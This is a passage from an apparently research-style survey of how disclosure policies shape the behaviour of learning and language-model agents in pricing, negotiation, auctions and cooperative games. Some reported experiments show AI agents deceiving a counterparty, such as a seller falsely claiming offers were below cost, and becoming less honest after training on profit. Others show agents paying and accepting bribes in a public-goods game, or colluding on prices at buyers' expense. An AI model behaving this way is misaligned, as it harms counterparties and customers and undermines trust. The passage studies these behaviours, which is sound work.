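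The trick fails because the orchestrator has only two actions. With two actions, swap regret can be at most twice the regret, so an agent that keeps one low keeps the other low too. With three actions it may not, as the following adaptation of Lin and Chen's example shows. A tool is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and the agent has these payoffs:

| Agent's action | Tool faulty | Tool sound |
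|---|---|---|
| Replace the tool | 0.1 | −1 |
| Rely on it | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The designer gains 2 if the agent waits when the tool is sound, loses 2 if it waits when the tool is faulty, and otherwise gets 0. An agent that reasons correctly waits only if the tool is at least as likely to be faulty as sound, so the designer can't average more than 0.

Suppose the designer and the agent play 400 rounds, and the agent keeps running totals as before. For the first 200 rounds, the designer sends "red" when the tool is faulty and "green" when it is sound. The agent learns to replace the tool after "red" and rely on it after "green". The designer then swaps the two messages for the remaining rounds.

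- Red now means that the tool is sound. Replacing it had earned a total of only 10 on red, and ten more rounds wipe this out. Relying on it has a total of −100 from the first half, so the agent waits for the remaining 90 reds. The designer earns 180.
- Green now means that the tool is faulty. Relying on it had earned a total of 100 on green, so the agent keeps relying on it until the end and loses all 100.

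The designer averages 0.45 per round, and the agent ends with nothing. The best fixed rule would also have earned the agent nothing, so its regret is zero. But its swap regret is 90, because it could have earned 90 more by relying on the tool each time it waited on red.

Lin and Chen prove that if an agent uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the designer can't do much better than the classical optimum in the long run, even if the designer knows the algorithm and keeps changing its policy. An operator that writes its own routing code can use such an algorithm, but several common learning algorithms lack this protection. The result also requires that the agent has no private information. In auctions, earlier work found that a seller can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret bidder that privately knows its own valuation.

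### Pricing algorithms that reversed the ranking

Theorems about regret limit what can happen in the long run but don't predict how a particular algorithm will respond to a policy. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) simulates that response for Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method.

Two sellers offer the same product, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. At price p, buyers want θ − p units, where the demand level θ is equally likely to be 6 or 10. The sellers can't see θ, but a third party can, and it wants them to earn as much as possible. It commits to one of three disclosure policies: saying nothing, revealing θ, or *upper censorship*. Under upper censorship, it always reports high demand as "high", but it reports low demand as "low" only with probability ρ and otherwise as "high". A "low" report is therefore always true, but a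 "high" report doesn't rule out low demand.

In theory, sellers can keep the price at the monopoly level if each would lose more from a price war than it would gain by undercutting the other once. Undercutting is most tempting when the sellers know that demand is high, so a vaguer "high" message helps them hold the price. They also need to be patient. The discount factor, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a seller values next period's profit relative to today's. Wang and Ye's formulas predict these average joint profits:

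| Disclosure policy | Discount factor 0.55 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Full disclosure | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Best upper censorship | 16.5 | 17.0 |

Silence should beat full disclosure only when the discount factor is below about 0.59. Above 0.6, the best censorship policy sets ρ to 1, which is full disclosure.

A Q-learning seller keeps a table estimating how much each price will earn in each situation, including future profits. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and it updates the estimate based on the result. In these simulations, a situation consisted of both sellers' last prices and, if the third party disclosed anything, the last two messages. Wang and Ye ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99.

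The best version of upper censorship earned more than full disclosure at every discount factor, as theory predicts for impatient sellers. It also beat a policy that added noise to both messages. But full disclosure earned more than silence when the sellers were impatient and less when they were patient, which is the reverse of the prediction. For very patient sellers, silence could beat every other policy. This reversal also occurred in a second market, where the two products differed.

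The best value of ρ didn't follow the theory either. The theory predicts that more patient sellers should get more truthful messages, but in the simulations the third party did best by telling impatient sellers more and patient sellers less. Upper censorship did better than full disclosure because Wang and Ye tried nine values of ρ at each discount factor. A designer that calculated ρ from the theory might have chosen a poor value.

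Wang and Ye don't identify the cause of the reversal. Part of the cause may be that each algorithm has less to learn without messages. With 11 possible prices, a seller that gets no messages has 121 situations to learn about, while one that gets messages has 484. Testing this would require changing the number of situations without changing the information sellers get.

These sellers gain at their customers' expense. If competition drove the price to zero, buyers' surplus (what the product is worth to them minus what they pay) would average 34. At the monopoly price, it would be 10 under silence and 8.5 under full disclosure. To make collusion harder, recent US proposals would restrict or ban third parties' use of competitors' non-public data. Wang and Ye warn that this could backfire if pricing algorithms are patient, because silence would then raise the sellers' profits.

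### How language models weigh evidence

Unlike a Q-learning seller, a language model can read a description of the disclosure policy and reason about it before it has any experience, but it may still update incorrectly. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Models read the evidence from a trial in three parts and decided after each one whether to convict. Some saw the most incriminating evidence first and others saw it last.

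By the end, both groups had seen the same evidence, so the order shouldn't have mattered to an agent that follows Bayes' rule. But Cheng and colleagues report that models of every size convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. They compare this to people's tendency to discount later evidence that contradicts their first impression. The rates they tabulate are for the first instalment (87% and 22% for GPT-5), when the two groups had seen different evidence, so they don't show the size of the bias.

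In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' stated probabilities correlated moderately with the correct ones. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

An order effect matters for information design because the standard theory treats two policies that convey the same facts as the same policy. With these models, a designer could change the decision by changing the order of the facts. An operator could also do this by accident, for example if its software always lists a worker's successes before its failures.

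The cost of incorrect updating is easy to calculate for the marketplace. Cheng and colleagues use a formula by the economist David Grether to describe common human errors. In terms of odds (the probability of "capable" divided by the probability of "incapable"), the formula is

odds after the message = (prior odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. The prior odds are 3/7. With the original policy, a capable worker is 7/3 times as likely as an incapable one to get a flag, so the strength of the evidence is 7/3. The odds after a flag are therefore 3/7 × 7/3 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

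- If β is 0.8, the orchestrator underreacts to evidence. It puts the chance that a flagged worker is capable at 46% and hires nobody. With the safer policy that flags 2/7 of the incapable workers, its estimate is 54%, so it hires all 50.
- If α is 0.8, the orchestrator gives too little weight to the fact that most workers are incapable. The marketplace can then flag about half of them and still get every flagged worker hired. It places 65 or 66 workers in 100, and the orchestrator does worse than if it had hired nobody.

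Errors can also add up. An orchestrator that underreacts to evidence and also requires at least a 55% chance would reject even the safer flag, because it would estimate the chance at only 54%.

Models respond differently to the same policy. When Cheng and colleagues showed models the evidence that most favoured the defendant and told them to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 22% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 argue for 475 claims, many of them controversial, to three small models and measured how far each moved towards agreement on a seven-point scale.

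| Receiver | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

After one round, Mistral had moved more than six times as far as Llama. After three rounds the gap was much smaller, and Qwen had moved least. These results suggest that a policy tuned to one model may fail when a vendor replaces it with another. The models are old, though, and the results don't show which one responded best, because contested opinions have no correct answer.

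Training can reduce such errors. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded small models for updating by a specified formula, the models' beliefs came closer to the formula's results, even in settings they hadn't seen in training. For one of the models, the average error fell from 24 percentage points to about 18. They also trained small models as persuaders. Those trained on receivers with various biases changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on receivers that followed Bayes' rule, and they were also more persuasive with GPT-5-mini. A designer may therefore do worse in practice if it plans only for receivers that follow Bayes' rule.

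However, measuring a model's beliefs isn't enough to predict what it will do. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) cites a study by Yamin and others that found models' choices systematically failed to match the probabilities they stated. An operator that wants to know whether an orchestrator will follow a flag should watch which workers it hires rather than ask how likely it thinks a worker is to succeed.

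### Taking a source at its word

In the theory, a receiver knows what the designer wants and discounts its messages accordingly, which protects the orchestrator from the marketplace. If the orchestrator took every flag as proof that a worker was capable, the marketplace could flag all 100 workers. The orchestrator would then hire all 100, including the 70 incapable ones, and its average payoff would be −0.4. The limit of 60 placements holds only if the receiver discounts the flags enough.

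Anthropic tested this kind of suspicion alongside its hidden profile experiment. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the honest scouts.

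Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that trusts every report and averages them, and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to what a listener with perfect knowledge of the liar would achieve, and the ordering was the same in four scenarios.

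The test was easier than the marketplace in that the listener could catch the liar by comparing reports, whereas an orchestrator with a single source has to infer dishonesty from its results or the source's incentives. But the test was also harder because the listener had no warning. A designer could tell its agents who wrote each message and what that party stands to gain, though Anthropic didn't test whether this helps.

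Making agents more suspicious of all flags also has a drawback, since an orchestrator that believed none of them would lose the benefit of honest ones. Anthropic points out that human institutions deal with this by changing incentives, for example by giving people reputations they could lose by lying. But agents mostly enter a market without a reputation or a colleague who remembers them.

### Whether reasoning agents reach an equilibrium anyway

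Kang argues that agents can make noisy choices and still end up close to an equilibrium. In Kang's argument, agents meet repeatedly and update their beliefs about each other's strategies. Each agent then picks one possible strategy for its opponent at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks that strategy is, and plays the best response to it. Kang considers this a better description of language models than exact maximisation, because a model generates its answers partly by chance.

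If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an agent that responds to one random guess has an expected loss, under its own beliefs, of at most the chance that two such guesses would differ. If it assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another, the expected loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02. As evidence builds up, the agent's choices become almost as good as exact best responses. Kang proves that the agents' play then gets close to an equilibrium for the rest of the game.

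The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The game has no fixed end, and every agent sees every action.
- Each agent considers a limited list of strategies that includes the one its opponent really uses.
- What the agent sees eventually rules out any strategy on the list that would call for a different response.
- The game isn't one of a class, including rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and best responding can conflict.

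An orchestrator that hires a worker only once, or can't see what other agents did, does not meet these conditions. Kang extends the result to agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, but the agents must still see each other's actions.

Kang also ran experiments with pairs of agents that used the same small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B. They played each of five games 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time. In the first condition, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted its opponent's next move before choosing. In the third, it named its opponent's likely strategy from a list, and a program simulated several plans against that strategy and picked the best.

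Agents reached some equilibrium with almost any method. In the last rounds, agents that predicted the next move played equilibrium actions 100% of the time in all five games, and agents that chose directly did so in four of them. But this measure counts mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as a success. Kang then asked for a particular cooperative equilibrium, described it in the prompt and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Predicting the next move and choosing directly both scored 0% in every game, while the method with simulated plans scored at least 99.5%. When agents also had to learn their payoffs, the simulated-plan method scored between 73% and 79%.

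Knowing that agents will reach an equilibrium should only slightly reassure a designer, since agents that share a goal can still settle on a worse equilibrium. The successful method also depended on software that evaluated plans for the model and on a list that contained the right strategy. An operator could build similar software for its own agents but can't assume that another company's agents have it.

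Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice when a policy needs them to make different ones. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In another, agents competing for limited bandwidth made 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.

In the shared-tool example, the best public message relies on one agent using the tool while the other stays away. If two copies of one model choose alike and both use the tool after that message, their average total payoff falls from 0.75 to 0. Private recommendations avoid this problem because the operator tells the two agents different things.

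## Experiments with language-model agents that trade and bargain

Erdogan and colleagues measured how language models respond to what they are told about one another, whereas the examples so far are mostly calculations of how agents should respond. They ran the same markets under different disclosure policies, changing only what each agent's prompt revealed about the others. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the main experiments, every agent in a market used the same model and was told to maximise its own gains.

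### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

| | Resource trade | Bargaining over one good | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | Two, with different stocks of two resources | A seller and a buyer | Three sellers and three buyers |
| **How they deal** | Up to eight messages, swapping any whole quantities | Two, four or six messages, taking turns | One price each, submitted at the same time, with no messages |
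| **Markets** | 90 | 15, each run with either side starting | 30 |
| **Least disclosure** | Only the agent's own values | Only its own cost or value | Only its own cost or value |
| **Coarse disclosure** | Also which resource the other agent prefers | Also that a price exists at which both would gain | Also the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs |
| **Full disclosure** | Also the other agent's exact values | Also the other side's exact cost or value | Also everyone's exact costs and values |

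In one of the trading markets, agent A starts with three units of X and one of Y, while agent B starts with one of X and three of Y. A values each unit of X at 5 and each unit of Y at 95, while B values them at 55 and 45. Their combined gain is largest when A swaps its three units of X for B's three units of Y. A then gains 3 × 95 − 3 × 5 = 270 and B gains 3 × 55 − 3 × 45 = 30, for a total of 300.

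B can do better by demanding all three units of X for a single unit of Y. B then gains 120 and A still gains 80, so A might agree, but the total falls to 200.

The agents can find the best swap if they know only that A prefers Y and B prefers X, which coarse disclosure reveals. B needs to know how strongly A prefers Y to make the greedier demand with confidence. If A valued X at 45 and Y at 55, it would lose 80 by accepting the same offer, so it would refuse. In this market, then, the exact values help B take a larger share but don't help the pair find a better trade.

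### Finding value and capturing it

Erdogan and colleagues separate these two effects with three measures:

- *Realised performance* is the score of the final outcome. In trade and auctions, it is the share of the largest possible total gain that the agents achieved.
- *Candidate quality* is the score of the best offer that any agent made, counting only offers that would leave neither side worse off. In auctions, it is the score the agents would have reached if every profitable pairing of a buyer and a seller had led to a sale.
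- The *realisation gap* is candidate quality minus realised performance.

If A proposed the full swap and then accepted B's greedier counteroffer, candidate quality would be 100% and realised performance 67%, a gap of 33 points. The agents would have found the best trade and then lost a third of its value while competing over the shares.

Replacing rankings with exact values had opposite effects on different models in the trading markets. The table shows realised performance for four of them.

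| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

With rankings, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already achieved about 97% of the possible gains, so exact values could hardly help them find better trades. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had much more room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while Grok 4.3 did better.

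Part of the problem was what Erdogan and colleagues call *extractive* counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain but lower the total. In the markets where B had more to gain from such offers, GPT-6 Sol's agents made an average of 0.63 per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. Compared with rankings, exact values raised B's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered A's by 22.5%.

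However, extractive offers don't always lower the final total. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them with exact values, but its total gains rose. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both agents gained from full disclosure in every group of markets.

### An auction with one chance to agree

The largest losses occurred in the auctions. The auctioneer pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, until a bid falls short of the asking price. Each successful pair trades at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price.

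| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered total gains for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Candidate quality stayed above 99% for every model, so the auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but their prices were too far apart for them to trade.

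Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If both know this, the buyer may bid 45 because the seller would still profit, while the seller asks 75 because the buyer would still gain. They then fail to trade and lose a joint gain of 40. Without the exact figures, neither knows the worst price the other would accept, and both may name prices closer to their own limits.

Game theory allows for this kind of failure. For a single buyer and seller who know each other's limits, any price from 40 to 80 is an equilibrium if both name it, but they have to choose the same price without communicating. Like the two workers choosing a library version, the agents have accurate information but still have no way to choose among several equilibria.

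The number of attempts probably affects how often agents agree. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller also submitted prices at the same time and traded at the midpoint, but they had up to six rounds and could send a message with each offer. Given both sides' exact limits, five models agreed in at least 98.8% of trials. The models and goods were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an operator who wants to publish exact values should give agents more than one chance to agree.

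### More agreements, less equal terms

When a single good is for sale, every agreement creates the same total gain, and the price only divides it. Erdogan and colleagues therefore score a bargain by how evenly the two sides share. If the seller's cost is c, the buyer's value is v and the price is p, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An equal split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.75 and a 95–5 split scores 0.19. Failure to agree scores 0.

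With four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If failures to agree count as zero, its overall score fell from about 0.59 to 0.22. With six messages, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the designer's goal. A platform concerned only with the number of sales would choose full disclosure for both models, but one that also wanted both sides to benefit would choose coarse disclosure.

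The agent that starts has a strong advantage once the limits are known. When the agents exchange two messages, the starter makes the only offer, and the other agent can accept or reject it. In theory, the starter should take almost all the gains, and GPT-5.1 did so. Under full disclosure, its sellers received 97.3% of the gains when they started and 0.4% when they responded. With coarse disclosure, they received 68.8% and 27.4%.

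In theory, longer conversations shouldn't change this. With four or six messages, the starter still makes the last offer, waiting carries no penalty, and the other agent must take that offer or get nothing. Grok 4.7 came close to this prediction even with six messages, when its sellers received 98.7% of the gains if they started. Most models split the gains much more evenly in longer conversations. When the number of messages rose from two to six, the average score of agreements under full disclosure rose from 0.02 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna and from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score of seven models and lowered those of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

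GPT-5.1 also seems to have taken advantage of being able to make the last offer. In six-message negotiations, it made an offer in the fifth message in 17 of 30 cases under full disclosure and 5 of 30 under coarse disclosure. It demanded more than in its previous offer in 13 of the 17 cases under full disclosure and 2 of the 5 under coarse disclosure.

### When a good deal is hard to find

With only two resources, a ranking is often enough to find the best trade. Erdogan and colleagues also tested markets with six and ten resources. With ten, some transfers reduce the total, and swapping everything each agent has in abundance achieves only 43% to 72% of the possible gains. Agents therefore have to work out which resources to trade.

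In these markets, disclosing exact values improved the best offer for all ten models and the final outcome for all but GPT-6 Sol, whose outcome barely changed. GPT-5.1 had lost nearly 9 points from full disclosure with two resources, but with ten it rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible gains. Adding resources also changed the opportunities for extraction, so the difficulty of finding a good trade may not be the only reason for the reversal.

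The same pattern appeared when two different models dealt with each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested every pair of four models in both roles. For some of the markets, the table shows how many percentage points higher realised performance was with full disclosure than with coarse disclosure.

| Models | Trade where B can extract more | Bargaining, small gain available | Bargaining, large gain available | Auction, wide margins |
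|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | +59.9 | −25.4 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −9.6 | +38.1 | −13.3 | −17.9 |
| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | −0.9 | +7.7 | −28.4 | −16.5 |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −1.1 | +64.1 | +5.2 | −15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.2 | +74.4 | +1.7 | −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | +18.9 | +77.7 | +8.8 | −10.2 |

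When buyer and seller had little to gain from a trade, every pair did better with exact figures, because only a narrow range of prices suited both sides. In one such negotiation with the least disclosure, GPT-5.1 was buying a good it valued at 26.6 from Claude Sonnet 5, whose cost was 22.4. GPT-5.1 offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Claude replied each time that the price was too low or below cost, although all three offers would have given it a profit. GPT-5.1's private notes show that it believed the false claim about cost, and the two never agreed. With exact figures, GPT-5.1 would have known that its first offer was profitable for the seller.

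When there was a lot to gain, many prices would have worked, and exact figures mostly helped agents claim a larger share. In those cases, all three pairs that included GPT-5.1 did worse with full disclosure. In the auctions with the widest margins, all six pairs did worse with it. Across all the auctions, full disclosure lowered gains by 4.9 to 14.6 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash had benefited from full disclosure when trading with copies of itself, but every pair that matched it with another model lost. An operator therefore can't choose a disclosure policy by testing each model only against itself.

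Other instructions might also change the results. The trading prompt told agents to seek the most valuable deal the other side was likely to accept and said that equal gains were not an objective. Agents with a duty to their counterparty, or with a reputation to protect, might use exact values less aggressively. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting. The error margins reflect variation between markets but not variation in a model's answers to the same prompt.

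### Giving the exact figures to a mediator

In the two-resource markets, giving agents exact values did harm because they used the values to bargain. Erdogan and colleagues also tested a version in which a third copy of the model acted as a mediator and was told to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted.

The ranking of the policies reversed in 30 markets where B had more opportunity to extract. When the agents negotiated directly, all four tested models did better with coarse disclosure than with full disclosure. The mediator did best with full information and came close to the maximum total. With less information, direct negotiation did better than mediation, because the agents could learn about each other by talking, while the mediator had to base its proposal on the information it had at the start.

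The mediator had a different goal and procedure from the negotiators, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of moving the information. The experiment also gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would usually have to ask the agents for them, and an agent may gain by exaggerating what it needs.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tried to reduce this problem by bringing in a model only after people had reached a deal. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In one condition, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a new deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

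A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide the deadline from the seller until they settle the price. After that, the seller can't use the deadline to raise the price, and the buyer keeps the original deal if the new one is worse. Settling terms first also protected the two agents that agreed to split a fee before learning who would earn it.

The pairs adopted the new deal 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms that people's own agreements almost never contained. Participants who had the mediator also rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Pairs without the mediator had no second stage, so some of the benefit may have come from getting another suggestion rather than from confidentiality.

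### Whether rankings also beat silence

Partial disclosure is the best policy only if it beats both full disclosure and silence. Erdogan and colleagues plot results for least, coarse and full disclosure, but mostly compare coarse with full. They give figures for all three in one trading market, chosen as an illustration, where two Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved 50% of the possible gains with least disclosure, 100% with coarse and 75% with full. This market isn't typical of Claude Sonnet 5, which did better with full disclosure than with coarse when averaged over all 90 markets.

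*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations with and without information about the other side's priorities. A buyer and a seller, both running the open model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, delivery and warranty. In some conditions, one or both agents saw a list that sorted the other side's priorities into critical, important and flexible. An agent scored 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for its ideal deal.

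| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the total is about 0.95 when neither agent sees the rankings and 0.99 when both do, though the seller does a little worse when both see them. The total falls to 0.87 when only the seller sees them, because so many of those negotiations fail. Cosentino and colleagues didn't test exact values.

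In a supply-chain experiment, sharing information between just two neighbouring firms brought benefits comparable to sharing it among all four. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, had agents play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer, each placing orders over 20 periods and trying to minimise its own costs. In this game, small changes in demand tend to cause large swings in orders further up the chain, and these swings were smaller when firms shared information. The experiment used three older open models, one with only 8 billion parameters. The result supports partial disclosure when sharing has a drawback, such as the risk of a leak, but it doesn't show that partial disclosure is better than full disclosure when there is no drawback.

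Limited disclosure may be less of a problem when agents can exchange more messages. In a smaller set of trading markets, Erdogan and colleagues extended conversations from two messages to twelve. GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 points with least disclosure and by only 2.8 points with full disclosure. Eight of the ten models benefited more from the extra messages when they started with less information.

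*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also found that private information didn't prevent agreement. Buyers who knew the demand for a product negotiated with sellers who didn't. Nine models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains, not counting delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. When Liang and Xu included losses from delay, those losses were 21% to 34% of the possible gains, so conversation is an imperfect substitute for disclosure when time matters.

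In an earlier benchmark, *GLEE* (2024), the effect of complete information also depended on the game. It improved both efficiency and fairness in negotiation games but reduced both in bargaining games. The reductions apparently occurred only when agents could exchange messages as well as offers, whereas the auction losses in 2026 occurred without any messages.

### Telling only one side

Knowing a rival's limit should help an agent get a better price, and in two-message negotiations it did help sellers that made the first offer. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact information only to the seller, its share of the gains rose for all ten models compared with coarse disclosure to both sides. When the buyer made the first offer, the seller's gains stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. This makes sense because a seller that can only accept or reject an offer needs to know its own cost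 but not the buyer's value.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had agents make simultaneous offers, the better-informed agent got the smaller share of the gains. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both agents' price limits and the buyer knew only the range the seller's cost came from, the buyer got 70% of the gains. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller got 68%. The other four models showed the same pattern.

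Because the uninformed agents didn't know the other side's true limit, they opened with a price beyond it in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. The informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more, perhaps because knowing that a deal was possible made them keen to reach it. They also made misleading claims about their own limits but gained little by doing so.

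The car sellers in the experiment by Cosentino and colleagues had a related problem. Their reasoning showed that they knew what the buyer wanted, but they gave it away without asking for enough in return. Requiring agents to state what they would give and what they wanted for it did not make the final deals more efficient.

These sellers were poor at capturing value, whereas GPT-6 Sol's traders often captured it at the other side's expense. A disclosure policy that is harmless with today's agents could therefore become harmful once a vendor trains them to bargain harder. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model on bargaining profits, it got better prices but became less honest. When they trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus in the conditions where one side knew more than the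 other.

### Who the others are and how they have behaved

Agents in all of these markets learn about each other's costs, values and preferences, but not about skills or risks. Two other experiments come closer to studying information about capability and safety.

An agent's underlying model is a rough guide to what it can do. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, placed 9 to 25 agents from up to five open model families in cooperative tasks. When agents could see one another's model family, they split into groups that preferred their own label, although nothing in the tasks rewarded this. They also used 55% more tokens on average to reach a decision. Neither effect appeared when the labels were hidden. An orchestrator may still need to know each agent's model family to assign work, but it could withhold the labels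 from the workers.

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, studied the disclosure of behavior closer to misconduct. In groups of five, each agent received 10 points per round and could pay into a shared pool, which grew before everyone received an equal share. A leader could fine members for contributing too little, but members could also offer the leader private payments. With GPT-5.6 Luna, leaders who cared only about their own earnings imposed an average fine of 7.7 points on members who contributed nothing, but only 1.8 points if those members had offered a payment.

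In some games, one member followed a script to contribute nothing and offer the leader one point every round. Baltaji and Varshney then compared groups that couldn't see one another's past conduct with groups that saw every contribution, offer to the leader, response and fine. The table gives the group's average earnings per round.

| Model | Leader's instructions | Conduct hidden | Conduct visible |
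|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Maximise own earnings | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| | Also maximise the group's | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| | Put the group's first | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Maximise own earnings | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| | Also maximise the group's | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| | Put the group's first | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Earnings fell in every row, though the small drop for GPT-5.6 Luna leaders who put the group first could be due to chance. When the other members of the GPT-5.6 Luna groups could see everyone's conduct, they offered leaders at least nine times as much in bribes. They could see from the record that bribery worked, much as agents in Vaid's coding teams could see that cheating was accepted. Claude Haiku 5.5 members didn't start bribing leaders, but their groups still earned less, and members under some leaders contributed less after seeing someone else contribute nothing.

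Without the scripted member, visibility had mixed effects. It lowered earnings by 7.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna groups whose leader cared only about its own earnings, and raised them by 9.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 groups whose leader put the group first. The other four combinations showed no clear change.

Baltaji and Varshney disclosed contributions, payments and fines together, so the damage could come from seeing a member contribute nothing or from seeing the leader leave this unpunished. If the free rider's example causes the damage, an operator could hide individual contributions from other members. If the leader's leniency causes it, hiding the record would let the leader keep taking payments, and the operator would need to show the record to someone who can replace the leader.

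## Computing and testing a disclosure policy

The linear program for the shared tool has two states and four combinations of actions, so it has only eight unknown probabilities. The number doubles with each extra agent that has two actions, so there would be 2,048 unknowns with ten agents, about 2.1 million with twenty, and more than two billion with thirty.

Most of these unknowns are often unnecessary. Suppose twenty agents have identical payoffs and the operator cares only about how many of them use the tool. The operator can then decide how many should use it and pick them at random. That leaves one probability for each combination of the two states and the number of users, from 0 to 20, or 42 in all.

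*Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) gives a method for agents that differ, provided each chooses between two actions and doesn't affect the others' payoffs. For twenty agents, the program has millions of unknowns but only 40 obedience constraints, so Dughmi and Xu work with its dual, an equivalent problem in which each constraint becomes an unknown. The designer then has to find, in each state, the group of agents whose action is worth most to it after adding a fixed bonus or penalty for each member.

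This is easy if only the size of the group matters, because for each size the designer can choose the agents with the largest bonuses. It is also easy if each agent adds more when more of the others act. If each adds less, as when several agents check the same work, the method guarantees about 63% of the best payoff, minus an amount the designer can make as small as it likes. The shared tool falls outside this model because a second user slows down the first.

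### When everyone gets the same message

Suppose a designer wants as many of twenty agents as possible to act, and none of them cares what the others do. With private messages, the designer can solve twenty separate problems, each as simple as the marketplace's. With a public message, it has to consider all the agents at once, because evidence that persuades one may put off another. It must choose which agents to persuade together, and there are about a million possible groups. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) points out that the linear program for a public policy therefore also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

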